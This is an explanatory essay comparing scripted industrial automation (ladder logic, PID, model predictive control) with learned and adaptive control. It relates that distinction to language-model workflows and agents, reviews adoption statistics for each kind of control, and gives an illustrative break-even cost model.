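# When firms choose learned control over scripted automation, and what that implies for agentic AI

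## What scripted automation and learned control are

Industrial automation is the use of control equipment to run machines and plants with little human intervention. A controller takes in measurements, such as a temperature, the position of a switch or a camera image, and uses a rule to choose an action, such as opening a valve, starting a motor or moving an arm. Most factories and plants use scripted automation, in which an engineer writes and tests the rule, then leaves it alone until the product or the equipment changes. A small share use learned control, in which a computer works out the rule from recorded data or repeated trials.

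Firms have chosen between scripted automation and learned control in industry for decades. They now face what looks like the same choice in office work, where software built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) can either follow steps that people fixed in advance or choose its own. The industrial record is useful for office work only if the systems being compared are similar. That is hard to judge because engineers, standards bodies and regulators use "adaptive" and "autonomous" differently, so it helps to start with the equipment.

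### Relays, PLCs and ladder logic

A relay is an electrically operated switch. Current through a coil pulls a set of metal contacts together or apart, and those contacts can feed the coil of another relay, so a cabinet full of relays can carry out logic. For example, a lamp wired through two contacts in series lights only when both are closed, while a lamp wired through two contacts in parallel lights when either is closed. In the 1960s a cabinet like this ran a typical automated production line. Its wiring was its program, so someone had to rewire it to change the order of operations.

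The programmable logic controller, or PLC, which reached factories around 1970, moved the logic out of the wiring and into memory. It is a rugged computer that repeats one short cycle for as long as it has power. In each cycle, it copies the state of every input into memory, works through the program from top to bottom while updating a stored list of outputs, then sends that list to the output terminals. Engineers call this cycle a scan, and it takes about 1 to 10 milliseconds. The program normally reads only the copied inputs, so a switch that flips during a scan has no effect until the next one.

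Ladder logic, the classic PLC language, looks like a relay wiring diagram. Each line, or rung, has conditions on the left and an output on the right. For example, a rung might turn on a lamp if A is on and B is off. Another rung might control a motor with a start button and a stop button. The start button makes contact only while someone presses it, so the programmer adds a second path around it, through a contact that closes whenever the motor is running. The motor then runs if start is pressed or the motor is already running, provided nobody is pressing stop. Electricians wire the stop button to pass current until someone pushes it, so a broken wire has the same effect as pressing stop, and the motor halts.

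A safety interlock is a condition that blocks or stops an action regardless of the rest of the program. On the same motor, a vibration sensor might cut the power and keep it off until a person presses reset. Chemical plants use the same idea on a larger scale. As Seborg explains in *Automation and Control of Chemical and Petrochemical Plants*, the control system compares each measurement with preset limits. It shows the operator a message if the breach is small and automatically shuts equipment down if it is serious.

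### Feedback loops and model predictive control

Ladder logic suits things that are on or off. Temperatures, pressures and flows vary continuously, and for these the standard tool is a feedback loop: measure the quantity, compare it with the desired value (the setpoint), and adjust something in proportion to the gap. The gap is the error, $e(t)$, setpoint minus measurement. The usual formula for turning an error into an action is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Seborg gives its ideal form as

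$$u(t) = \bar{u} + K_c\left[e(t) + \frac{1}{\tau_I}\int_0^t e(t')\,dt' + \tau_D\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right]$$

Here $u$ is the action, such as how far a steam valve opens, and $\bar{u}$ is its resting value. The three terms in the bracket respond to the current error, the error added up over time, and how fast the error is changing. Someone has to set the gain $K_c$ and the two times $\tau_I$ and $\tau_D$.

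Suppose a tank should be at 80 °C and is at 76 °C, so the present error is 4 degrees. The accumulated error is 20 degree-minutes and $\tau_I$ is 10 minutes, which adds 2. The tank is warming, so the error is shrinking by half a degree a minute, and with $\tau_D$ at one minute the rate term subtracts 0.5. The three terms sum to 5.5. With a gain of 2 percentage points of valve opening per degree, the valve opens 11 points beyond its resting position. The accumulated term removes small errors that would otherwise persist, and the rate term reduces the correction before the temperature overshoots.

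One PID loop handles one measurement and one valve. It does badly when many variables affect each other, when effects arrive after a long delay, or when the plant has to run close to a limit without crossing it. Model predictive control (MPC) handles these cases by using a mathematical model of how the process responds. At each step, the controller takes measurements and uses the model to predict the effects of various sequences of moves. It searches for the sequence that keeps the predictions closest to the targets while staying within the limits, makes the first move in that sequence, then repeats the process. Large installations control as many as 40 quantities by adjusting 20 others.

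Engineers usually build the model from tests on the plant itself. They deliberately disturb the inputs, record the response and fit equations to the data. Seborg notes that these tests can run around the clock for days or weeks. So the most established "advanced" method in process control already contains a model that a computer fitted to data, which complicates the distinction between scripted and learned control.

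### Taught robots and trained policies

An industrial robot arm follows a task program, a set of instructions for its motions. A common way to write one is to "teach" it, by moving the arm by hand or steering it with a teach pendant, which the OPC Foundation, an industrial software standards group, describes as a hand-held unit linked to the control system. The programmer stores a series of positions, and the controller later plays them back. Some programs fix only the stored positions, while others also fix the route between them.

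The word "teach" is misleading here, because a purely taught arm only replays a recording. If the workpiece sits ten centimetres to the left, the arm still goes to the workpiece's original position, since the program covers only the cases the programmer showed it. The usage is also changing. In its draft revision of the robotics vocabulary, ISO (2025), the international standards body, counts programming by algorithms that use sensor data as a form of teach programming.

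Reinforcement learning is a different matter. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, illustrate it with the Half-Cheetah, a simplified running robot that exists only in a physics simulator. At each moment the simulated robot is in some state (the angles and speeds of its joints) and its controller, which the field calls a policy, picks an action, a set of torques. The simulator returns the next state and a number, the reward, which here could be the running speed. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

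$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at the first step, $r_1$ the reward at the next and so on, and $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In the common actor-critic method one trained function (the actor) chooses actions while another (the critic) estimates how much reward each choice will bring in the long run, and the algorithm keeps shifting the actor towards choices that the critic scores highly. A simulator allows millions of these trials with nothing to break.

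In learned control, people don't write instructions for how the system should run, but they still specify the reward, the list of measurements and the range of permitted actions. A badly chosen reward is therefore as much a human error as a badly written rung of ladder logic.

### AI agents and workflows

*Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, divides software built on language models into workflows and agents, a distinction similar to the one in industrial automation. In a workflow, people write the code that decides which step comes next, and some of the steps call a language model. One pattern, prompt chaining, passes the output of one model call to the next in a fixed order, sometimes with a programmed check between them. For example, the software might draft an outline, check it, and then write the document. In another pattern, routing, a model sorts an incoming customer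 message into a category and ordinary code sends it down the matching path.

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses the steps. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a search function or a program that edits files. It requests a tool, the surrounding software runs that tool and returns the result, and the model chooses what to request next. The loop ends when the task is done or a stopping condition is met, such as a maximum number of rounds. An international standard on AI terms (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines "AI agent" far more broadly, as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds and acts towards its goals, which arguably includes a thermostat. The narrower sense is more useful for a comparison with industry.

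Scripted automation and learned control can overlap. Anthropic classes as a workflow a pattern in which a central model breaks a task into subtasks that were not defined in advance and hands them to other models. People set the overall procedure, and a model decides the subtasks within it.

### Two questions: origin and change

All of this equipment can be sorted according to who or what produced the rule that leads from input to action, and whether that rule can change while the system is in use.

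In scripted automation, people write the rule, and it stays the same until people change it. In learned control, a computer fits the rule to data or finds it by trial, and it may or may not keep learning afterwards. A learned rule that no longer updates once it is in use is a frozen policy. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, calls such an algorithm "locked" and notes that the AI-based medical software it has cleared has typically been locked.

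Whether a controller is scripted or learned depends on its origin, which inspecting the finished controller may not reveal. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) restates the classical fact that a PID controller, in the step-by-step form that computers run, is exactly a small neural network with a memory. The memory holds the running total of the error and the last error, and three adjustable weights, one for each PID gain, read it out. The paper then uses a standard training procedure to find the weights, with no example controller to copy and only an objective to minimize. Training reached the same best gains from every starting point. The resulting PID controller responds to any sequence of errors exactly as a hand-tuned one with the same gains would, so no inspection of it could show whether it was trained or tuned by hand.

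(The result is narrower than the title suggests. The cost looks only one step ahead, and training needs to know how strongly the action moves the plant. It does not follow that gains learned this way are best over a long run.)

If a scripted controller and a learned one are identical, they behave and fail identically. Their origin still matters to a firm deciding how to obtain a controller. The firm pays for engineers' hours to script one and for data and trials to train one, and it ends up with different evidence about why the rule is what it is. Origin also matters more as the rule grows. An engineer can read three fitted gains and judge whether they are sensible, but nobody can do that with a few million fitted weights.

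European law draws nearly the same boundary. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) separate a building phase from a use phase, much as the questions of origin and change do. However, the guidelines count expert systems as AI, although these are scripted by the definition above because human experts supplied their rules. The guidelines also exclude some systems that were fitted to data by a computer, including linear regression used in optimisation and machine-learned estimates that feed an established physics model. The legal definition has reason to differ from a technical one because it determines who has legal obligations.

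The question about change applies to the rule a system follows, not to its stored state. A PID loop can respond to the same error differently on Monday and Tuesday because its running total differs, but this isn't learning, because the rule that uses the total stays the same. The distinction is harder to draw for an AI agent that keeps notes between tasks. Even if its model is frozen, a note such as "this supplier's invoices list the tax separately" will alter what it does next month, so the note is in effect a small new rule.

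### Adaptive, autonomous, non-deterministic, learned

These four words describe separate properties, and a system can have any of them without the others, though people often treat them all as near-synonyms for "clever".

*Adaptive* is about change in use. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the idea to a 1957 definition in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021): an adaptive system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to do better. An early recipe, the MIT rule of 1958, was

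$$\dot{\theta} = -k\,e(t)\,\nabla_\theta e(t)$$

The rule keeps moving the setting $\theta$ in whichever direction shrinks the error, at a speed that depends on the constant $k$ and the size of the error. People wrote the rule, and it stays the same while the setting changes. Vernade and colleagues demonstrate a later, related method on a simulated joint whose friction drops sharply partway through the run. When that happens, the controller retunes itself and keeps tracking its target.

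Adaptive control and reinforcement learning both involve learning, but usually at different times. A reinforcement learner typically trains over many separate episodes before it is used. An adaptive controller learns while in use, during a single continuous run where, as *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) puts it, "you get one go." A policy that is frozen after training is therefore learned but not adaptive.

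Gain scheduling changes a controller's settings without learning. Engineers design several sets of PID gains for different operating conditions, and the controller interpolates between them according to a measured variable. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares a gain-scheduled controller built from two such designs with a fixed PID controller and one tuned by reinforcement learning, and groups the gain-scheduled controller with the "adaptive" strategies. Although its gains change during operation, the controller is scripted because engineers set the rule for changing them in advance.

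*Autonomous* describes a system's independence from people, but standards disagree on what it requires. ISO (2021) defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from its current state and sensing, without human intervention. Much ordinary scripted machinery has some autonomy in this sense. ISO/IEC reserve the word for a system that can modify its own intended domain of use or goal without outside control or oversight. Hardly anything in a factory qualifies, and most of what the robotics standard calls autonomy would count as automation under this definition. Calling a plant "autonomous" therefore conveys little unless the speaker names the standard. Under the looser, more common definition, a system can be autonomous without learning, as when a PLC runs a pumping station all night with nobody there.

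*Non-deterministic* means that the same input and the same stored state can lead to different actions. Some learned policies assign a probability to each action and draw one at random, which helps during training because the learner tries different actions. Others output a single action. After training, an operator can often remove the randomness. In the one-step setting of Félix-Arredondo and colleagues, a randomised controller does worse than one that always takes its average action, by an amount that grows with the spread of its actions. A frozen neural controller that outputs a single action is as repeatable as a ladder program, though much harder to read. Language models commonly draw their words at random, which probably explains why people who meet learned systems through chatbots expect all of them to be erratic. Scripts can be random too. Hand-written network programs, for example,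 have long waited a random interval before resending a message.

### Hard cases

A **self-tuning PID loop** can mean at least two different things. One is relay auto-tuning, which *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) credits to Åström and Hägglund in 1984. The controller briefly switches its output up and down by a fixed amount $h$, so that the process starts to oscillate, and measures the height $a$ and period $T_u$ of the oscillation. *IOGRUCloud* (2026), which describes a climate-control platform for indoor farming, uses the standard formulas to calculate the settings from these measurements. The "ultimate gain" is $K_u = 4h/(\pi a)$, the proportional gain is $0.6K_u$, the integral time is $T_u/2$ and the derivative time is $T_u/8$. If a swing of 10 points in the output makes the temperature oscillate by 2 degrees every 8 minutes, $K_u$ is about 6.4, the proportional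 gain is about 3.8, and the two times are 4 minutes and 1 minute. The test takes 15 to 30 minutes per loop. This is barely learning, because the settings are calculated from data using formulas that people wrote and stay fixed afterwards. It automates what an engineer does when tuning by hand.

*IOGRUCloud* adds a neural network with only three hidden units, which monitors the control loop and corrects the gains while the system runs, within a range that the designers set. The controller combines a PID formula written by people, starting gains derived from a test, and learned corrections that keep changing.

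Model predictive control (MPC) with a fitted model is best described as a mixture of scripted and learned control. People wrote the targets, the limits and the search procedure, but the model was fitted to plant data. The controller uses both parts to recompute its moves at each step, so nobody directly wrote or trained the resulting rule from measurement to valve position. If MPC counts as learned control, the process industries have used learned control successfully since the late 1970s. If it counts as scripted, learned control in the same plants is rare and recent. Anyone who quotes a share for "AI in process control" has therefore classified MPC one way or the other, often without noticing.

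In a camera-guided robot, a camera finds a part on a conveyor, software computes the part's position, and the arm runs a written motion shifted to that position. ISO's definition of an industrial robot system includes both vision equipment and the task program. The motion is scripted, but the vision may be learned, if a neural network finds the part, or written, if an engineer programmed the software to look for an outline of a certain size. Even learned vision only determines where the arm performs the scripted motion, so a vision error can send the arm to the wrong place but cannot produce a new movement.

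A frozen neural policy is learned control, even though it does not adapt in use and may be deterministic. When its owner retrains it and installs the new version, the plant has a new controller, just as it would after a PLC reprogramming. The European Commission likewise holds that a system may keep learning after deployment but does not have to in order to count as AI.

Suppose a language model drafts a ladder program for a PLC, and an engineer checks it and loads it. Read literally, "rules defined solely by natural persons" no longer fits. But an engineer can read, test and edit the program, no plant data went into it, and the language model plays no part in running the machine. It makes most sense to call this scripted automation that was cheaper to write, so long as a person really does take responsibility for the program. If models began to rewrite it overnight using the previous day's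 production data, with nobody checking, the answers to both questions would change.

**A language model inside a fixed workflow.** As with the camera-guided robot, ordinary code fixes the order of the steps, and the language model makes a judgement within one of them, such as whether a message is a refund request. A wrong judgement sends the message down the wrong path, but that path is still one that somebody built in advance.

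| System | What people wrote | What data or trial supplied | Does the rule change in use? | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder logic on a PLC | All of it | Nothing | No | Scripted |
| Gain-scheduled PID | Formula, gains and schedule | Nothing | No, though the gains move | Scripted |
| PID with relay auto-tuning | Formula and tuning recipe | Three gains, from one test | Only when someone repeats the test | Mixed, close to scripted |
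| PID with a neural tuner | Formula and bounds on the gains | The gains, continually | Yes | Mixed and adaptive |
| MPC | Targets, limits, search method | The process model | Only when engineers refit the model | Mixed |
| Camera-guided robot | The motion | Often the recognition of the part | Usually not | Mixed, or scripted if people wrote the vision too |
| Frozen neural policy | Reward, inputs, permitted actions | The rule from input to action | No | Learned |
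| PLC code drafted by an AI | The request and the approval | Nothing from the plant | No | Scripted |
| Language model in a fixed workflow | The order of the steps | The judgement within a step | Usually not | Mixed |
| AI agent | Tools and stopping conditions | The choice of steps | The model usually not; its notes may | Learned |

### Why real systems are mixtures

Half of the rows in the table are mixed, and a whole plant is more mixed than any one of them. Plants layer their controllers by speed. PID loops at the bottom act as often as several times a second. MPC sits above them, runs less often, and sends them new setpoints rather than sending commands to valves. Above MPC, calculations that coordinate whole units may run every one to four hours. In a survey of control in the process industries, Craig, Aldrich and colleagues say that advanced control usually has to optimise those setpoints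 to make a significant economic difference. A refinery that adopts a learned component therefore keeps its scripted loops and adds the new component above them, with fixed operating limits on the whole system.

Researchers who start from the learning side end up with similar stacks. Vernade and colleagues combine reinforcement learning, which determines how the simulated robot should run, with adaptive controllers that keep each joint on course when its mechanics change. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues add a learned correction to an existing PID. The correction is zero at the start of training, so the controller initially behaves exactly as before. On three families of benchmark plants, further training from a heavily tuned PID lowered the long-run cost by 1.9 to 3.5 percent. When it started from generic gains, the same method fell short of its 5 percent goal in every family and did worse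 than the tuned PID alone in the two nonlinear ones. At least in those tests, much of the value came from the existing tuning of the conventional controller.

The two questions work best on one part of a system at a time. Asking whether a whole refinery or customer-service department is "scripted or learned" invites a misleading answer. So does a survey question about whether a site "uses AI", because the correct answer is yes even if the site has only one neural network among thousands of PID loops.

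## How widely each kind of control is used

Figures on how far learned control has spread are hard to compare, because people use the word "adoption" for at least four different things.

### Four meanings of adoption

In a trial, a firm runs a controller for a limited time, usually with engineers standing by, to find out whether it works. In a routine installation, a plant relies on the controller every day, as one chemical plant run by the Japanese company ENEOS Materials does with a reinforcement learning controller. The share of sites is the fraction of plants or firms that have at least one such controller. The share of control decisions is the fraction of all adjustments to valves, motors and setpoints that such controllers make.

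To tell whether firms in general want a control method, we need to know how widely they use it, because a successful trial shows only that the method can work somewhere, and a routine installation shows only that one owner thought it worth keeping. Use can be measured as a share of sites or a share of control loops, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose an oil company has ten refineries, each with 2,000 PID loops and one MPC controller that chooses the setpoints for 20 of those loops. MPC is then present at 100 percent of the sites but directs 1 percent of the loops. Real companies can look similar. Shah (2019) reports that Saudi Aramco installed software for monitoring controller performance on about 15,000 PID loops and 50 MPC applications, or 300 loops for every MPC application.

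Control decisions are hard to count directly, and a raw count would be misleading. PID loops act more often than MPC, so PID accounts for nearly all control decisions, even in a plant where MPC determines how hard the plant runs. The share of loops under each kind of control is a usable substitute, though it understates how much money depends on MPC.

### PID loops and MPC installations

The most detailed count of PID loops comes from a survey that Honeywell, a maker of control systems, carried out in 2000. Two of its employees, Desborough and Miller, reported the results in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*. The survey covered 11,600 regulatory controllers, the kind that hold one quantity at its setpoint, at 18 sites in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper. On average, 97.3 percent of a site's controllers used PID, 1.7 percent used other feedback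 methods, and 1 percent did not use feedback. Even sites near the bottom of the range used PID for about 95 percent of their controllers. Honeywell probably surveyed its own customers rather than a random sample of plants, but a bias would have to be enormous to overturn the finding that PID dominates.

Recent papers that give a percentage mostly repeat older figures. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) puts the PID share of process control loops at over 95 percent, citing earlier publications. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) also describes PID as dominant at this level but gives no percentage. PID almost certainly still runs the great majority of loops, but the familiar 95 percent is not a current measurement.

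The standard count of MPC applications comes from Qin and Badgwell (2003), who surveyed vendors. The vendors reported more than 4,600 applications through 1999, over twice as many as in a survey five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67 percent of the applications with a stated industry. Petrochemicals and chemicals also had a significant number, though MPC took longer to enter those industries. Use was growing in pulp and paper, food processing, aerospace and cars.

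Each vendor decided what to count as one application, which might be a controller for a whole chemical plant or a car engine controller that had sold several thousand copies. The largest on record, at an olefins plant, tracked 603 outputs and adjusted 283 inputs, while the smallest had one variable. The total also leaves out systems that companies such as ExxonMobil and DuPont installed themselves under licence, and any that operating companies developed in-house. The total is therefore a poor guide to market share, but it is enough to show that MPC had become a routine product by the end of the 1990s.

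Those applications probably directed only a small share of control loops. Desborough and Miller estimate that the continuous process industries had about three million regulatory controllers. If each of the 4,600 applications had set the targets for 20 of them, MPC would have directed 92,000 loops, or about 3 percent, all of which still ran PID. The figure of 20 is a guess, but doubling it gives only 6 percent.

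A count of installed controllers is at best an upper limit on use, because an installed controller may be idle or have no real effect. In a separate sample of 26,000 PID controllers, Desborough and Miller classed 36 percent as "open loop", meaning that for more than 30 percent of the recording the controller was in manual mode or its output was stuck at a limit. Some were idle for good reason, such as a bypass controller needed only at startup. Many others were obsolete, or an operating problem prevented their use. As many as 30 percent of MPC controllers were inoperative, and operators had restricted a similar number so tightly that they had no real effect. Conditions may have improved since. An article from ISA, the professional society for automation engineers, contrasts a 1993 finding that more than 30 percent of PID controllers ran in manual with recent monitoring data that show advances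 across the industry.

Nobody seems to have replaced the 1999 count with a comparable one. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) cites Qin and Badgwell for its MPC figure.

### The 2018 survey of control specialists

Samad and colleagues had better recent evidence of another kind. They belong to the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), a worldwide organization of control engineers and researchers. In March 2018 the committee asked its members to rate the practical impact of a list of control methods as high in several sectors, high in one sector, medium, low or none, and to give a forecast for each method. Of the 77 members, 66 replied.

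| Method | High impact in 2018 | Low or no impact in 2018 | Forecast of high impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| System identification | 65% | 5% | 72% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Intelligent control | 24% | 38% | 59% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

System identification means fitting a mathematical model of a process to recorded data. Engineers use "intelligent control" loosely, commonly for neural networks but also for fuzzy logic, in which people write approximate rules such as "if the tank is rather hot, close the valve a little". Some of what the respondents had in mind therefore counts as scripted under the definition used here, so the 24 percent does not measure learned control alone.

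National member organisations, IFAC's technical committees and existing members nominate the committee's members, most of whom work in industry or have spent most of their careers there. They can therefore judge which methods matter in the plants and products they know, and the gap between 62 and 18 percent is wide enough that it is unlikely to be an accident of who replied. But they gave opinions about each method's impact, not counts of the controllers that use it. PID ran nearly every loop in the Honeywell survey, yet about one member in eleven rated its impact as only medium.

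The results for single industries rest on very few people. Of the 34 respondents with a background in the process industries, 59 percent gave MPC a high rating and 9 percent gave adaptive control one. The figures were 64 and 29 percent for the 14 with a background in aerospace, and 60 and 30 percent for the 10 from the car industry. This means that about four aerospace specialists thought adaptive control had made a large difference. Engineers often associate adaptive control with aerospace, but according to Samad and colleagues, commercial aircraft still used gain-scheduled PID loops in 2020.

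The low scores may be too low. Samad and colleagues concluded that respondents were often unaware of successful applications, because several committee members personally knew of cases where adaptive control and other advanced methods had a substantial impact. Companies may keep such uses confidential or have no reason to publish them. This would hide some adaptive and learned controllers from the panel, but it would also hide some MPC, which still scored far higher.

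The forecasts are more doubtful. Members expected use of intelligent control to rise the most, from 24 to 59 percent, but they expected gains for 14 of the 16 entries on the list. They expected only PID and estimation (working out quantities that no sensor measures directly) to fall. People who specialize in advanced control may well be too optimistic about it. The forecast period is also unclear. IFAC's summary and the caption to the published results both give five years, which would have ended in 2023, while Samad and colleagues quote the survey question as covering the next ten.

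No later survey appears to have tested these forecasts. *IFAC Industry Committee* (Samad and Brooks, 2023) lists the committee's activities over the previous three years and does not mention a repeat of the 2018 questions. The committee's other published survey, in IFAC's *Survey results*, covers needs and opportunities for control research. The 59 percent for intelligent control is therefore what specialists expected in 2018, not evidence of the level industry has since reached.

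### Robots, and the missing figure for learned ones

Robot statistics are much more recent. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, an increase of 11 percent. China installed 354,000, or 59 percent, followed by the United States with almost 38,500 and Japan with about 36,200. The federation, which is the industry's trade body, expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the country's electrical and electronics industry bought the most robots, 96,400, while car makers and the metal and machinery industry each bought just under 79,000.

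These figures count robot arms regardless of how they are controlled, so a welding robot that replays stored positions counts the same as a picking robot that finds parts with a neural network. The federation credits artificial intelligence and machine vision with expanding what robots can do, but doesn't say how many robots use either. There appears to be no official or industry count of industrial robots that use learned perception, or of those that use learned motion.

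Robots last for years, so sales of new ones limit how fast the mix can change. Robots installed in 2025 make up about 12 percent of the stock. Even if all of them used learned vision, most of the world's robots would still be older machines.

The nearest official measure comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which asks firms about seven AI technologies. *AI technologies* (2025), from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes one of them as enabling machines to move "by observing their surroundings and making decisions autonomously". Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that 1 percent of EU firms with at least ten people used this technology in 2021. CDE Almería's *8% of EU enterprises used AI technologies in 2023* gives a figure of 0.9 percent for 2023.

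That category is a poor match for learned motion in factories. It includes self-driving vehicles and drones, and a warehouse cart that steers by hand-written rules could arguably qualify. A camera-guided arm with learned vision might instead fall under image recognition, which 2.2 percent of firms used for any purpose in 2023. The denominator also includes hotels, shops and consultancies that are unlikely to buy robots. The only safe conclusion is that machines of this kind were uncommon across the economy, with no sign of growth between 2021 and 2023.

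### What firms report about robots and AI

Ordinary robots are more common, though most firms don't use them. In 2018, 7 percent of EU firms with at least ten people used an industrial or service robot, according to Eurostat figures reported in Daily Sabah's *EU data 7 percent of enterprises used robots last year* (2019). Use rose with firm size, from 5 percent of small firms to 12 percent of medium ones and 25 percent of large ones. Among manufacturers, 16 percent used industrial robots. By 2022, about one in five large companies used industrial robots and one in ten used service robots, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions.

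Service robots don't necessarily use learned control, since people can write the rules for both service and industrial robots. Eurostat's definitions, as given in Budapest Business Journal's *Hungaryʼs ratio of robot use among lowest in EU*, distinguish the two by where they work and how independently. Service robots have some autonomy and can work in complex surroundings, whereas industrial robots mostly work in structured spaces behind safeguards.

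AI use has risen much faster in the same series of surveys. The share of EU firms using at least one AI technology rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 8.1 percent in 2023 and 20.0 percent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. In Germany, the share rose from 26 percent in 2025 to 37 percent in 2026, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (Destatis, 2026).

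Hardly any of this growth is evidence about control. In 2025, the most common uses among EU firms were analysing written text (about 12 percent of firms), generating pictures, video or audio (10 percent), and generating text, speech or code (9 percent). A manufacturer that uses a chatbot to write brochures counts as an AI user even if all its machines run on ladder logic.

In Eurostat's 2021 survey, fewer than 10 percent of manufacturers used any AI, and 40 percent of those users had it in production processes, so roughly speaking, below 4 percent of all manufacturers used AI in production. Learned control must have been rarer still, because production uses can include inspecting finished goods or predicting when a bearing will fail, neither of which controls anything. The true figure is probably higher now, five years later, but the growth in overall AI use since then doesn't show how much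 higher.

Estimates of how many companies use AI also vary between surveys. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, reported in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (September 2026) that 57 percent of companies use AI, 20 points above the official figure for the same year. Differences in the sample or the wording can produce such a gap without either survey being wrong, and surveys of AI agents have the same weakness. Nine in ten companies in Bitkom's survey also regarded themselves as only at the beginning with AI, which suggests that companies counted as users have generally not handed over much of their work to it.

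### MPC spread much further than adaptive and learning methods

MPC has spread more widely than adaptive control, even though it is newer. Adaptive control dates from the 1950s, about two decades before MPC entered industrial use. Yet vendors had installed thousands of MPC applications by 1999, and in 2018 about 41 of IFAC's 66 respondents credited MPC with high impact, against 12 for adaptive control. One difference, Samad and colleagues point out, is that MPC grew out of industrial practice, while adaptive control is one of the "crown jewels" of academic theory.

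The same preference shows up within MPC. Nearly all of the applications that Qin and Badgwell counted used linear models, in which doubling an adjustment doubles its predicted effect. The other 93, about 2 percent, used nonlinear models, which could be built with neural networks. One commercial product, Aspen Target, first fitted a linear model and then trained a neural network on the remaining errors. When the plant moved outside the range of the training data, the product used only the linear model. Its vendor reported six applications.

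The 2 percent figure is low partly because linear models work well for most refining processes, and refining was the biggest market. The nonlinear applications were spread more evenly, with 22 in chemicals, 21 in polymers, 18 in air and gas processing and 13 in refining. Some firms used a more flexible model where a linear one was a poorer fit for the process, but not many did.

No comparable count exists for reinforcement learning. The 2025 survey of its use in process engineering notes that many proposals for basic feedback control try to improve PID rather than replace it. In one, an agent trains on a wide variety of simulated processes so that it can quickly tune a PID controller for a new process. In another, researchers build the PID formula into the neural network itself.

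Industry does fit models to data. System identification, which supplies the models for most MPC in process plants, scored slightly higher than MPC in the 2018 survey. Thousands of MPC installations use an explicit model of this kind and operate within targets and limits that people set. But controllers that learn which action to take, or that keep changing their own settings unattended, have remained uncommon by every available measure.

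## Cost: when writing the rules costs more than learning them

Learned controllers may have stayed uncommon simply because scripts are cheaper. A script usually costs little to set up, but someone has to revise it whenever the product or equipment changes. A learned controller costs more up front because it needs data, training and testing, but it may then handle new cases at little extra expense. Which is cheaper depends on how many changes a firm expects and how much the controller's mistakes cost.

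### A cost model

Over its working life, a controller costs its owner roughly

$$C = F + Vc + N(r + eL)$$

$F$ is the cost of setting up the controller, which covers equipment, engineering, any reorganisation of the firm's work and, for a learned controller, data and training. $V$ is the number of variants of the task that the controller has to handle, such as a new part or a new order of operations, and $c$ is the cost of adding each one. $N$ is the number of decisions the controller makes, and $r$ is the running cost of one decision. $e$ is the share of decisions it gets wrong, and $L$ is the average loss from an error, including scrap, stopped production and any legal claim.

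A script's specification cost is what a firm pays to write the rules for a task, test them and rewrite them when the task changes. It consists of $Vc$ and the rule-writing part of $F$.

Let $s$ stand for the script and $l$ for the learned controller. They cost the same when

$$F_s + Vc_s + N(r_s + e_sL) = F_l + Vc_l + N(r_l + e_lL)$$

and solving for $V$ gives the break-even number of variants:

$$V^* = \frac{F_l - F_s + N\left[r_l - r_s + (e_l - e_s)L\right]}{c_s - c_l}$$

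The numerator is the extra cost of learned control before any variants are added, and the denominator is how much it saves on each variant. If both are positive, learned control is cheaper than a script only when there are more than $V^*$ variants.

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real plant.

| | Script | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost, $F$ | $20,000 | $150,000 |
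| Cost per variant, $c$ | $5,000 | $500 |
| Decisions, $N$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Running cost per decision, $r$ | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate, $e$ | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Loss per error, $L$ | $50 | $50 |

The learned controller costs $130,000 more to set up than the script. It also makes 400 more errors (500 against 100), which add $20,000 at $50 each. It saves $4,500 per variant, so it recovers this extra $150,000 at about 33 variants. A firm with ten variants would pay $75,000 for the script and $180,000 for the learned controller. With a hundred variants, it would pay $525,000 for the script and $225,000 for the learned controller.

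If an error costs $500, the extra errors cost $200,000 and the break-even rises to about 73 variants. If an error still costs $50 but AI tools cut the cost of scripting a variant from $5,000 to $1,000, the learned controller saves only $500 per variant and the break-even rises to 300. With both changes, it rises to 660. If scripting a variant became as cheap as adding one to the learned controller, the learned controller would never break even.

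Learned control can also cost less when there are no variants, if it makes fewer mistakes. If the two error rates were swapped and each error cost $500, the learned controller would save $200,000 in error costs but cost $130,000 more to set up.

The model holds the total number of decisions fixed, which suits a plant that divides a steady output among more products. A growing firm may instead add 30,000 decisions with each new variant. At $50 an error, the break-even is still about 33 variants. At $500, the extra errors on each variant cost $6,000, more than the $4,500 saved, so the learned controller never becomes cheaper. A firm that expects to grow therefore needs to know the cost of errors per variant as well as the cost of programming.

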